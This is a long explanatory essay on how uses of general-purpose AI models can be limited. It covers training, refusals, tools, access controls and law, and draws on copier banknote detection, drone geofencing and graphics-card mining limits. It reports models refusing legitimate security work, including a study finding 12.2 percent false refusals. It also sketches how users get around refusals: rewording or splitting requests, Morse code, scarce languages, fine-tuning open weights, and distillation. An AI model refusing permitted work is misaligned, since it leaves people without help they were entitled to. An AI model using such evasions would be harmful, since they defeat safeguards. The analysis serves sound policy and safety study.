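# Limiting what general-purpose AI models are used for

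## What it means to limit the uses of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that performs many distinct tasks, including tasks its developer did not plan for. The same model may translate a contract, summarize a medical paper and repair a computer program. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act similarly defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer puts it on the market. The tasks can all belong to a single field. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a biology model as general-purpose if it both solves chemical synthesis equations and generates treatment plans.

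Developers, employers or governments would rather the model did not perform some of the tasks in that range. Limiting a model's uses means narrowing the range, by methods that run from leaving a subject out of the training data to prosecuting people who misuse the model. The maker of a narrow product can start from its intended purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) illustrates how this becomes harder as a system gains uses. A system that detects skin cancer in images has one intended purpose, a system that detects both skin cancer and potholes has two, and a general-purpose system can have many more, along with uses nobody intended. Developers also cannot write rules in advance for abilities that nobody expects. The paper recalls that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model for processing ordinary language, unexpectedly turned out to be able to write simple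 computer programs.

### From training to product

A language model consists of an architecture (the layout of its calculations) and a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers pre-train a model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting abilities come from patterns in the data, and nobody picks them one by one.

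Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They may show it good answers to imitate, or adjust its weights to favor answers that people rate highly. Much of a model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from this stage.

Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed, and people steer the model with text. A company that builds a product on the model normally places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. The model processes both as text, so the system prompt can tell the model to refuse certain uses but can't guarantee that it will.

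Serving the model means running it on computers that accept requests and return answers. Users may reach it through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and an AI system as one or more models plus an interface, any other components and the configuration that connects them. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat window, content filters and web access. An AI agent is also a system, in which the model can use tools and take a series of actions toward a goal.

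EU legislators wrote in *Recital 97* of the AI Act that general-purpose AI models should be defined separately from AI systems for the sake of legal certainty. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that existing definitions do not clearly separate the two. This matters because a limit on a system can leave the model unchanged. In one of their cases, Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not change the model's weights, which the data may already have influenced.

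### Capability, behavior and use

Suppose someone pastes in a program and types "find the security flaw in this code." The sender might be the program's maintainer, who wants to repair it, or an intruder who wants to break into the computers that run it. In both cases the request is the same, the task requires the same skill, and a correct answer points to the same faulty lines and explains what is wrong with them.

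Capability is what a model can do if nothing holds it back, which here means spotting the flaw. Behavior is how the model responds to a particular request, for example by explaining the flaw, refusing, or replying vaguely. Use is what a particular person does with the model, for a purpose and in a setting. The two uses here diverge after the model answers, when the maintainer repairs the flaw and the intruder exploits it to break in.

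OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a nearly identical request to explain why the company's restrictions had created friction for people working in good faith. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives another version, a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be a defensive test or the first step in a breach. Subjects like this are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

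Suppose 1,000 such requests arrive, all worded identically, 990 from maintainers and 10 from intruders. A filter that uses only the wording and refuses 90 percent of requests will, on average, stop 9 intruders and turn away 891 maintainers. If the operator lowers the rate to 10 percent, the filter will stop 1 intruder and turn away 99 maintainers. No refusal rate separates the two groups, because telling them apart requires some further fact, such as who holds the account, who owns the code, or what else the account has asked for.

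A user's statement that they are authorized is poor evidence, since an intruder can type it too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts that students wrote while defending live computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused 21.8 percent of the prompts in which students said they were authorized and 11.6 percent of the rest. The prompts with that statement might have been riskier, so the researchers reworded them without it, and refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7 percent. The models are old, and the percentages are probably a poor guide to current ones, but an unverified claim of good intent is still just as easy to fake.

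### Five places for a limit

One way to limit a model's uses is to limit *what the model has learned*. A developer can leave material on a subject out of the training data (data filtering), or train a finished model to lose a capability it already has (unlearning). Researchers have also tried confining a capability to a removable part of the model. A model that cannot find security flaws cannot help the intruder, however the intruder phrases the request, but it cannot help the maintainer find them either.

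A developer can also limit *what the model is trained to answer*. The model keeps the skill but declines to use it. Most developers aim such refusals at harmful requests. Scoping goes further by making the model answer only requests of a chosen kind and refuse all others, including harmless ones. Developers can use training to narrow or widen the range of requests a model answers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less of the work that security professionals do.

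*The tools and permissions around the model* are a third place to set limits. A classifier (a model that sorts text into allowed and not allowed) can check both requests and answers. Permissions matter most for agents. An agent that can read the maintainer's code but has no network connection may find the flaw, but it cannot use it to attack a server. It also cannot do legitimate work that needs a connection.

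A provider can also limit who may use the model. It can require accounts, check identities, grant more access to users who meet stated conditions, and revoke access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists steps a developer might take after discovering a danger, including blocking particular users, capping the number of answers per hour, and shutting the model down. All of these measures work only while the developer controls access to the model.

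Finally, *rules backed by penalties*, such as a provider's usage policy, a license, or a statute, can address use directly. A law can punish the break-in and not the repair, even though both people sent the same request. But rules do not physically stop anyone, and their effect depends on somebody detecting the violation and finding the person responsible.

Who can remove a limit depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Open weights let researchers examine the model, small companies adapt it to a neglected language or trade, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But they also move control of most limits from the developer to whoever holds a copy.

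| Where the limit sits | Who can remove it from a hosted model | Who can remove it from an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has learned | The developer, by further training | Anyone with the data, skill and computing power to teach the missing subject |
| What training has taught it to answer | The developer, and sometimes customers with permission to fine-tune | Anyone able to fine-tune a copy |
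| Tools, filters and permissions | The company that operates the system | Anyone who runs a copy without them |
| Who may reach it | The provider | Anyone who has a copy and passes it on |
| Rules backed by penalties | The provider for its policy, lawmakers for the law | The developer for its license, lawmakers for the law |

Removing a limit is different from getting around it or ignoring it. Tricking a hosted model into answering does not change its training, and a law remains in force after someone breaks it.

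Opinions differ on which of these places deserves the most effort. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that defenses against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, because the model lacks the context it would need. For example, a phishing email, which lures its reader to a malicious page, can read just like an ordinary email. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts part of this argument but holds that some measures belong in the model. Developers mostly combine several measures. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it could not rely on restricting knowledge alone or on vetting users alone.

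### Two pressures on every limit

Users can try to get around limits by rewording a request or splitting it up. An intruder whose request is refused might ask for a "code review" instead, or ask what each function does and piece the answer together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of car theft in which one conversation asks how to reach the ignition switch in an older car and a separate one asks which wires start it. Each question is innocuous alone. People have also got past refusals by writing in Morse code or in languages that are scarce in the training data. Many current models resist these tricks, but attackers keep finding others, and one crowdsourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Rewording works best against trained refusals and filters, because both depend on what the request looks like. It helps much less when the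 model lacks the necessary capability or network connection.

The other pressure on limits is that people can turn to other copies and other models. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The weights of a hosted model might leak or be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Developers can also use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, so part of a hosted model's ability can spread without anyone having access to its weights. The simplest option for an intruder is to switch to another provider's model. At the start of 2026, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests.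 If the gap stays that small, a limit on the most capable hosted model may give defenders some months, which they would need to use to fix the flaws.

### What would count as success

Evaluating a limit requires measuring both how many forbidden uses it prevents and how many permitted uses survive. The first measure alone is misleading, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. The 12.2 percent that Campbell and colleagues found concerns the second measure, since every request was legitimate and every refusal was therefore a false positive. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of security tests for language models, checks both whether models help with risky requests and whether they refuse legitimate ones. It also scores how much an answer reduces the work that remains before an attack. This is more informative than a count of refusals, because a general explanation of a flaw and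 a working attack both count as answers.

The two measures trade off against each other. OpenAI conceded that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without severely affecting defensive uses. How much of one to give up for the other depends on the harm at stake. Turning away 891 maintainers to stop 9 intruders might look reasonable if the flaw is in a power grid, but it looks absurd if the flaw is in a hobby project.

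Cost is the third measure. Filters need extra computing power, cleaning a huge training set is expensive and error-prone, and somebody has to check identities. Users also face delays and sometimes lose privacy. When OpenAI offered its more permissive security model, it warned that it might limit arrangements under which it keeps no record of requests to that model.

The fourth measure is durability, which is whether the limit still holds after users have had time to reword their requests, someone has fine-tuned a copy, and the next model has come out. A limit can do well on the other three measures at release and fail this one within weeks. Tests on fixed lists of requests will not detect this failure, because no one in them is trying anything new.

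The evidence on these measures is uneven. Conceptual arguments can show that a kind of limit must fail or have drawbacks if certain assumptions hold, but not how often this happens. Experience with other multipurpose products shows what manufacturers, courts and regulators did when a useful device also served harmful ends, though none of those devices took instructions in plain language. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one method, but they often use small models and attacks that the researchers chose themselves. Deployed systems face real users with real motives, but the provider usually holds the records and decides what to publish. Legal cases show what a court will enforce against a defendant who has already been identified, but provide no evidence about users who were never caught.

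## Arguments about whether a multipurpose tool can be confined to some uses

Anyone who wants to confine a tool to its proper uses must first decide what those uses are. Philosophers of technology have approached this through theories of function, or what a tool is for. Two everyday cases show where the theories disagree. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) mentions people who open letters with a dinner knife. It also describes a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and later has it answer questions about life-threatening allergens. Suppose that nobody planned for the model to answer allergen questions, and that customers began asking them on their own.

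### What a tool is for

One family of theories ties function to intention. If only the designer's intention counts, the knife is for cutting food, and opening a letter falls outside its function. But the philosopher Karen Neander holds that users can assign functions too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*. Someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe, believing that the heel can deliver a hard blow, gives the heel that function. By the same reasoning, the knife becomes a letter opener as soon as somebody chooses it to open a letter. That makes it hard to explain why opening letters still seems like a secondary use. The restaurant's model raises a different problem. Its developer wanted it to be useful for almost anything, which covers allergy advice in a general sense, although nobody had allergy advice in mind.

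Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas base their account of function on the use plan, a series of considered actions in which someone uses an object to reach a goal. The plan for a coffee maker, for example, includes adding water and filling the filter with grounds. Designers devise these plans and pass them on to users. In *Produced to Use* (2009), they explain that a person is justified in calling a capacity of an object its function if three conditions hold. The person must believe that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it, be able to justify those beliefs, and have either received the plan from others or communicated it to them.

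On this theory, use is proper when it follows a plan that society has endorsed, typically because recognized designers devised it. Prying open a paint can with a screwdriver or opening a letter with a dinner knife is sensible but not proper. An object can have more than one established plan. People take aspirin, for example, in occasional high doses to relieve pain and in daily low doses to prevent blood clots.

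Houkes and Vermaas noted in 2009 that devices with ever more functions, such as cell phones, fit this scheme poorly. Such devices play a role in many plans, "or none clearly." General-purpose models are a more extreme case. The developer's plan may amount to little more than typing a request and reading the answer, while the restaurant's plan covers only taking orders. Allergy advice is outside the restaurant's plan, but the same answer from the same model could be proper in a product a clinic designed for allergy patients. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a related view that two systems with the same technical function can be different artifacts if they operate in social settings with different norms.

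Other theories put less weight on intentions. Beth Preston distinguishes system functions from proper functions. A plate under a potted plant has the system function of a saucer, because that is its causal role there. Its proper function is to hold food, because people have kept making plates for that purpose. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) gives a software example of a causal role, a spam filter within an email system. The knife functions as a letter opener while someone opens letters with it, but manufacturers do not keep making dinner knives for that reason. The restaurant's model functions as an allergy adviser once customers rely on its answers. Giving allergy advice is not its proper function, because people have no history of building such models for the good allergy advice they gave.

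These theories can support criticism of a use. *Social Norms in Artefact Use* (Scheele, 2006) argues that proper functions give people "institutional reasons" for using things in certain ways. The restaurant can tell customers to ask a waiter about allergens, and lawmakers can attach duties to a stated function, as EU product law does with a product's intended purpose. But a customer can still type a question about allergens. Don Ihde, a philosopher whose work is discussed in *Mimetic Poet* (2024), calls it a "designer fallacy" to think that designers can build purposes and uses into a technology. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) also points out that the way people use an object can eventually become its proper function, whatever its maker intended.

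Some attempts to restrict use by design could succeed even if Ihde is right. Manufacturers have built some copiers and drones to refuse particular jobs, and a model can refuse far more kinds of job than a copier can. The harder problem is blocking the unwanted uses without losing many of the others.

### Permission depends on facts outside the request

A skeptic about such limits can argue as follows:

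1. Whether a use is permissible depends partly on who is asking, for what purpose and in what setting.
2. People with good purposes and people with bad ones sometimes send the same request.
3. A limit that depends only on the request has no basis for treating these people differently.
4. Such a limit must therefore block some good uses or allow some bad ones.

Maintainers and intruders can both ask a model to find the flaw in the same code. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a similar example from biology, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The answer could help a legitimate researcher, or it could help someone modify a virus to evade the immune system. Wybitul calls refusing the legitimate user an over-refusal and answering the malicious one an under-refusal. Under-refusals can do more damage than any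 single answer suggests, because a user can combine answers that each look harmless into information the model is supposed to withhold.

The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on how often honest and malicious users send the same request. If almost no honest person would send a particular request, a filter can refuse it and make few mistakes. The content of an answer also gives some indication of how much harm it could do. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on models that refuse to help users evade unjust or absurd rules, includes a test for dual-use knowledge, which is whether someone could take the dangerous knowledge from a helpful answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different context. Instructions for forging an identity document meet this test, while advice on getting around a pointless office dress code normally does not. A developer can use the test to decide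 where to be strict without knowing anything about the user, but it can't distinguish an honest locksmith from a burglar when both ask how to defeat a lock.

The usual reply is that somebody can supply the missing facts. Under Wybitul's proposal, providers would work with experts to sort sensitive topics into categories and decide what proof users must provide for each one. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, instructions for CRISPR gene editing require an identity check, and knowledge about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. When the model produces an answer in a restricted category, the system checks the user's credentials. If the user lacks them, the system can refuse or, in doubtful cases, keep more detailed records and review the answer before sending it.

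A provider could also use an account's history, or ask an employer to vouch for the setting its staff work in. The evidence should be hard to fabricate. Wybitul notes that existing safeguards mostly infer context from what users write.

This reply accepts the argument's conclusion and gives up the kind of limit the argument applies to. How verification affects honest users depends on what the provider did before. If it refused everyone who made a given request, verification gives honest users a new way to get an answer. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, which seems slightly too strong, since some people with valid credentials will misuse what they obtain. If the provider answered everyone, verification puts a new burden on honest users to stop a few others.

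That burden may be small in some fields. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, and that a basic identity check costs less than $2 per user. But verification also links people's names to their questions, and it may exclude researchers in countries that do not issue the necessary certificate. It also does not reveal anyone's purpose, since a certified virologist may intend harm and an amateur without a certificate may just be curious. Good evidence about users therefore reduces both kinds of error but cannot eliminate them.

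### Permitted and forbidden tasks share skills

A developer could avoid checking users by building a model that is good at permitted tasks and incapable of forbidden ones. The argument against this is that complicated tasks consist of simpler skills, such as reading a program or planning a series of steps, and that permitted and forbidden tasks draw on the same skills. If so, removing any skill to block a forbidden task would also damage permitted ones.

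In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) show how a complicated ability can depend on simpler ones. They trained small neural networks on strings of 0s and 1s. Each of four simple tasks was to determine whether a particular group of four digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The combined task was to do this for all 16 digits together. Of 40 networks whose training included the simple tasks, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, while none of another 40 trained on the combined task alone did. The successful networks probably worked out the answer for each group and then combined the four results.

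Even if a model needs broad training to acquire a narrow ability, it may not need to keep everything else it learned. Michaud and colleagues tried to remove neurons from trained networks so that one group of tasks survived and another disappeared. The two groups were often entangled, but the degree varied with the random starting point of training, and sometimes they could be separated cleanly. Training the network further on the wanted tasks before removing neurons, with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer of them, also made separation possible. Michaud and colleagues call the exercise fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need broad training on text.

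The weakest premise is that forbidden tasks use only skills that permitted tasks also need. Making a virus more dangerous takes reading, arithmetic and planning, which any general-purpose model should have, but also specialist knowledge that most users never need. A model without that knowledge could still translate contracts and repair programs. Vaccine researchers would lose something, but most people would not notice. The argument is much stronger for computer security, where maintainers and intruders need the same skills until the last step.

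Even specialist knowledge may be difficult to remove. Wybitul, drawing on earlier research, reports that developers struggle to define a capability precisely, to remove it without damaging others, and to identify which training examples produced it. How well developers can separate one capability from others may differ by subject, and researchers have begun to measure this by leaving out or isolating particular kinds of knowledge.

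Michaud and colleagues connect this to an unresolved question about what makes models general. If a model's breadth comes from many separate mechanisms for particular tasks, a developer should in principle be able to copy the useful ones into a smaller model and leave out the rest. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be impossible to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

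### Building specialized systems instead

Some researchers would rather not start with a system that can do everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model of advanced AI called comprehensive AI services, in which many task-focused systems together perform every task that a single general agent could. Drexler argues that AI is valuable because it performs tasks, so a general agent would be no more useful than these services. He also argues that the services are easier to direct and oversee, partly because people can set them to compete with and criticize one another. He concludes that developers should build and coordinate such services instead of a general agent, which would be riskier.

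Drexler gives the example of a self-driving car that passengers can talk to, which would have separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what people mean. Because developers build such a system by combining specialized components, they don't have to remove skills from a universal system without damaging others. A component may still contain broad knowledge. For example, a translation service could use extensive knowledge of the world to translate well, but only be able to translate text.

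The proposal mainly addresses the danger of a self-modifying agent that pursues its own goals, and it offers less protection against people who misuse AI. Drexler intends the full range of services, which includes developing new services, to be as general as any single agent could be. He also concedes that services can be put to good or bad uses and could "empower bad actors." An intruder with access to every service would have a general-purpose tool. Specialization therefore helps limit use only if people can access some services but not others.

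Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, told the industry committee of Canada's House of Commons that legislation should cover general-purpose systems in particular, because they could be the most dangerous if misused. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he said stricter oversight of these systems would also encourage developers to make specialized ones. Bengio argued that most applications in business, science and medicine need a system for one kind of question. He said developers could also turn a general model into one whose knowledge is limited to certain questions, which would make it "much more innocuous."

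One objection is that narrow products now usually start from general training. According to Michaud and colleagues, the best models for mathematics and programming also contain knowledge of Roman history and home cooking, and most models for a single field are fine-tuned general models. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after the proposal, illustrates the economics with invented figures. If training a system from scratch costs $1 trillion per task, three tasks cost $3 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion to train and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the same three cost $1.002 trillion. The two approaches cost the same for a single task, but the general model's advantage grows with each additional one.

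The essay still predicts some specialization, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But if most products are built from a few general models, flaws in those models can spread to many products. The general model also still exists after a company makes a narrow product from it, so limiting the product does little good if an intruder can get the original. On the other hand, having only a few developers of such models could make them easier to control.

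It is also unclear whether specialized models made from general ones lose their other abilities. Michaud and colleagues made small models for Python programming by cutting parts out of a general language model and briefly retraining what was left. This worked better than training small models from scratch. But the researchers did not check whether the smaller models could still do things other than programming, so the result is better evidence about efficiency than about safety. Testing Bengio's claim that a specialized model is more innocuous would require that check.

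Another objection is that buyers want generality. Some jobs are broad, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that a system that did a chief executive's work would benefit from being extremely general. Even for a narrow job, a general model may be the most convenient purchase. Coglianese and Crum observe that many users take one "off the shelf" for a single function, which they compare to keeping a Swiss army knife only for opening mail. This is compatible with Bengio's remark that most applications call for something specialized, since people who need a specialized tool can still buy a general one because it is easier to get. Heavier duties on general systems might change that choice by making them more expensive, but would have less effect on buyers who want the generality itself.

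### Regulating a tool with many functions

If general-purpose models remain in wide use, regulators have to govern them as they are. Coglianese and Crum, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, start with how societies regulate knives. Airports keep them out of aircraft cabins, hospitals count surgical instruments so that none are left inside a patient, and youth camps set age limits. Many governments restrict who may carry switchblades in public, and the criminal law punishes people who stab others. Most of these rules apply to a place, a person or an act rather than to the knife itself.

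AI is harder to govern because it varies in several ways at once. Coglianese and Crum call the range of purposes that AI serves *use heterogeneity*. Some of it comes from many specialized tools, and some from single tools with many uses. Different uses encourage different designs, so models also differ in architecture, training data and training procedure (*design heterogeneity*). Retraining can later change a model's behavior.

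*Problem heterogeneity* is the resulting variety of harms. A model may misread a cancer scan or brake a car too late, and a chatbot may contribute to a teenager's self-harm. The same error can also be more serious for some users than for others. An experienced lawyer will probably notice that a model has invented a court case, but a prisoner representing himself may not.

Because of this variety, Coglianese and Crum reject what they call prescriptive regulation, which tells firms exactly how to design a product or how people may use it. A regulator writing such rules for a general-purpose model would need to foresee what millions of users will do with it, which often surprises even the developers. A rule that suited one architecture might make no sense for another. Coglianese and Crum also stress that models change, and compare them to a Swiss army knife that can reshape its own blade to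 fit the task.

More flexible approaches include *performance standards*, which specify the result a product must achieve and let the firm decide how. This can work when a general model is part of a product with one well-defined job, such as checking citations. But a standard for taking restaurant orders accurately would not cover questions about allergies if nobody had foreseen them. Regulators also need a way to test compliance, which may be difficult even for problems they did foresee.

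*Disclosure* rules require firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI, or to publish how well their AI performs. These rules might encourage firms to compete on safety. However, firms can learn to score well on the required tests without reducing the real problems, and many customers will not understand a technical report.

*Liability* lets people seek compensation after a harm, so nobody has to predict the harm. But it comes too late to protect the first victims, and courts may struggle to decide who was responsible. In the restaurant case, it might be the model's developer, the supplier of its training data, the company that built the ordering system, or the restaurant. Very strict liability could discourage useful products as well as dangerous ones.

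Coglianese and Crum favor *management-based regulation*, which requires each firm to run a process for managing its own risks. A developer would have to investigate how people might use its model, write a plan for the risks, and adopt procedures such as audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. It would then monitor the results, revise the plan and document the changes. Users would have a way to report problems. Government inspectors or outside auditors would check both the plan and whether the firm was following it, and regulators could order an emergency audit if they learned of a serious defect.

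The main advantage is that regulators would not need detailed knowledge of every model, because the firms, which know their own models best, would do the initial work. Scrutiny could also vary with a model's capabilities and setting, just as rules about knives vary with blade length and are stricter on aircraft. Coglianese and Crum call this arguably the only strategy equipped for the variety of AI, although they would combine it with the others. They base this view on its use in other industries with varied and changing risks.

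Much depends on who checks the developers. A developer knows more than a regulator about how people use its model, but it earns money from that use. Coglianese and Crum want regulators to have enough money, expertise and technical tools to keep up, and they warn that firms may relax their efforts if regulators stop paying attention.

Risk management requirements also leave the hardest choices open for someone who wants to stop particular uses. They can require a developer to detect and respond to intruders who ask its model for security flaws, but they do not determine how many software maintainers the developer may refuse in doing so.

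## How copiers, drones and other multipurpose products have been restricted

Makers of other multipurpose products have also had to decide how many honest customers to turn away to stop a few dishonest ones. Color copiers, drones, graphics cards and made-to-order DNA all have many legitimate uses, and suppliers of each have tried to block one kind of use without restricting the rest. Such a limit plausibly lasts when the forbidden use has recognizable features, few firms supply the product, and the owner gains little by removing the limit.

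### Copiers and image software that detect banknotes

In 1985 only two companies sold color copiers, at more than $40,000 each. Prices then fell, and counterfeiters began using the machines. According to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), office copiers produced $1 million in fake US notes in 1990 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. The report's committee worried less about professional counterfeiters, who print in bulk and leave a trail the Secret Service can follow, than about ordinary people who might copy a few notes on impulse. One of its scenarios was an office worker who suddenly needs several hundred dollars and tries the copier at the end of the day. The committee thought the best deterrent against such people would make the copies obviously wrong, and that manufacturers could build it into the machines.

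Central banks put a pattern of small circles, known as the EURion constellation, on many banknotes, and color copiers that detect it will not print the note (Murdoch, 2006, *Software detection of banknote images*). This restriction does not depend on knowing what the user intends. Police can also trace counterfeits to some copiers. Shell (1999), in *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full-Colour Photocopies*, describes how examiners used Canon's anti-counterfeiting technology to link a particular copier to bundles of fake Canadian notes.

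By the late 1990s people could also counterfeit money with a scanner, a home computer and a printer. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorized a system to deter this. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 members, developed it. The system relies on a digital watermark in the banknote's artwork, according to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*. When a program detects a protected note, it stops and refers the user to a website about the rules for reproducing money. The central banks gave the code to manufacturers for free, and Adobe added it to Photoshop in October 2003. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the Federal Reserve would not reveal how many other companies used it.

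The detector is in a machine or program that the customer owns. Manufacturers adopted it voluntarily and could presumably leave it out of their next product. Users have less say, but in *Software Detection of Currency*, an analysis of how the software behaves, Murdoch (2004) judged that someone with the right skills could probably bypass the check fairly easily. Murdoch's later work also found that the software missed some altered images of notes.

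Honest users mainly lose the ability to work with pictures of money. In January 2004, when customers began complaining online, Adobe's Kevin Connor sent the central banks a draft reply, which a Federal Reserve official forwarded in *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004). In it, Connor conceded that Photoshop would block people from scanning their own banknotes even for lawful purposes. He suggested that they request approved images from the central bank.

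Connor's reply concerned images that did show banknotes. Adobe was much stricter about false alarms on other images. Murdoch reports that the company rejected earlier versions of the detector because they produced too many false alarms, and that the released version seemed to err toward letting banknotes through. The system is therefore good at not blocking unrelated images such as holiday photos, but it cannot distinguish a counterfeiter from a designer making a brochure. Users were still making the same complaint 22 years after the detector was introduced. In *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it* (Ripps, 2025), a photographer describes being unable to open a picture of a receipt with some cash. He points out that US law permits color illustrations of money under certain conditions, and an Adobe employee replies by explaining what the system is for.

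This limit has lasted. The central banks extended their agreement with Digimarc, which supplies the watermark technology, through the end of 2029. They still pay for the work, although Digimarc (2026) reported that their budget for it was $1.8 million lower in 2025 than in 2024.

It is harder to tell how much counterfeiting the detectors prevent. Of the fake notes passed in the United States in fiscal year 2005, inkjet printers produced $29.2 million worth and copiers and laser printers only $2.2 million, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). The detectors in copiers may explain this difference, but inkjet printers were also much cheaper and more common, and the 1993 committee had predicted for that reason that casual counterfeiters would come to prefer them. The share of counterfeit notes detected in the United States that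 were made digitally rose from less than 1 percent in 1995 to 54 percent in 2005, so the detectors did not stop people from counterfeiting with office equipment.

Counterfeits have since become rarer relative to genuine money. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) puts them at no more than about 1 in 40,000 notes in the United States, compared with an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for 2005. Judson attributes the decline at least partly to more secure banknotes and better public education. Nearly 90 percent of the fake notes in denominations of $20 and below are still of low quality, the kind people typically make with inkjet printers or copiers. Nobody can say how much of the decline is due to the detectors without knowing how many people gave up when their software wouldn't open an image of a banknote.

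### Drones with no-fly zones

DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, used geofencing, a limit based on location, to keep its drones out of restricted areas. The drone used GPS to compare its position with a map of these areas, warned the pilot if it was near one, and would not fly into one (Fortune, 2015). The areas included airports, power plants and the White House, and DJI planned to add temporary ones, such as around stadiums during events. A competitor, 3D Robotics, introduced a similar feature the same week, while smaller companies such as Hexo supported the idea but had not fully implemented it.

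A drone's coordinates show whether it is near an airport, but not whether the pilot has permission to fly there. Fortune noted that an airline might have reasons to use drones for checks. Like the banknote detector, geofencing identified the restricted thing accurately but blocked lawful and unlawful uses alike unless somebody made an exception.

DJI replaced the no-fly zones in its drone software with "Enhanced Warning Zones," starting in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, and on January 13, 2025 in the United States. Pilots now receive a warning and decide for themselves whether to continue, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*. The law was not relaxed, and pilots in the United States still need authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly in these areas. DJI's apps now show the FAA's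 map data.

DJI described removing its no-fly zones as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators," according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). The change would help pilots who have permission to fly where the old software blocked them. Newsshooter reported that DJI also said geofencing had always been an educational tool and never a means of enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with software that stopped drones from crossing a boundary.

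DJI (2025) also said the update was in line with the aims of the FAA's Remote ID program, under which drones broadcast their identity and location. If the authorities can identify a drone in the air, they can pursue a pilot who breaks the rules, and the manufacturer has less reason to block the flight. But a warning and the threat of a penalty protect an airport less well than blocking the flight does when a pilot is careless or does not expect to be caught. The timing also surprised observers. PetaPixel noted that the update came while drones were interfering with the response to wildfires in Los Angeles and the United States was considering a ban on DJI.

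DJI withdrew the geofence by choice about nine years after Fortune described it, so its end does not show that it had failed. Estimating how many flights it prevented would require comparing violations before and after the withdrawal, while allowing for the growing number of drones and for Remote ID.

### Graphics cards that slow down for cryptocurrency mining

Graphics cards are designed to draw images for video games, but they can also do many other calculations quickly, including those for cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by making enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. In early 2021, miners were buying so many of Nvidia's GeForce cards that gamers had trouble finding them. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the company would halve the hash rate (the number of guesses per second) of its new RTX 3060 card and sell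 miners a separate line of products called CMP. Mining was lawful, so the purpose of the limit was to reserve a scarce product for the gamers it was designed for.

Nvidia said in PC Gamer's *Nvidia is halving the hash rate of RTX 3060* that the graphics card's driver, the software that lets a computer use it, looked for "specific attributes" of the algorithm for mining Ethereum, then a popular cryptocurrency to mine. If the driver found them, it cut the mining speed by about half. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reported that the protection was not in the driver alone. This mattered because customers owned the card and could install different software on their computers.

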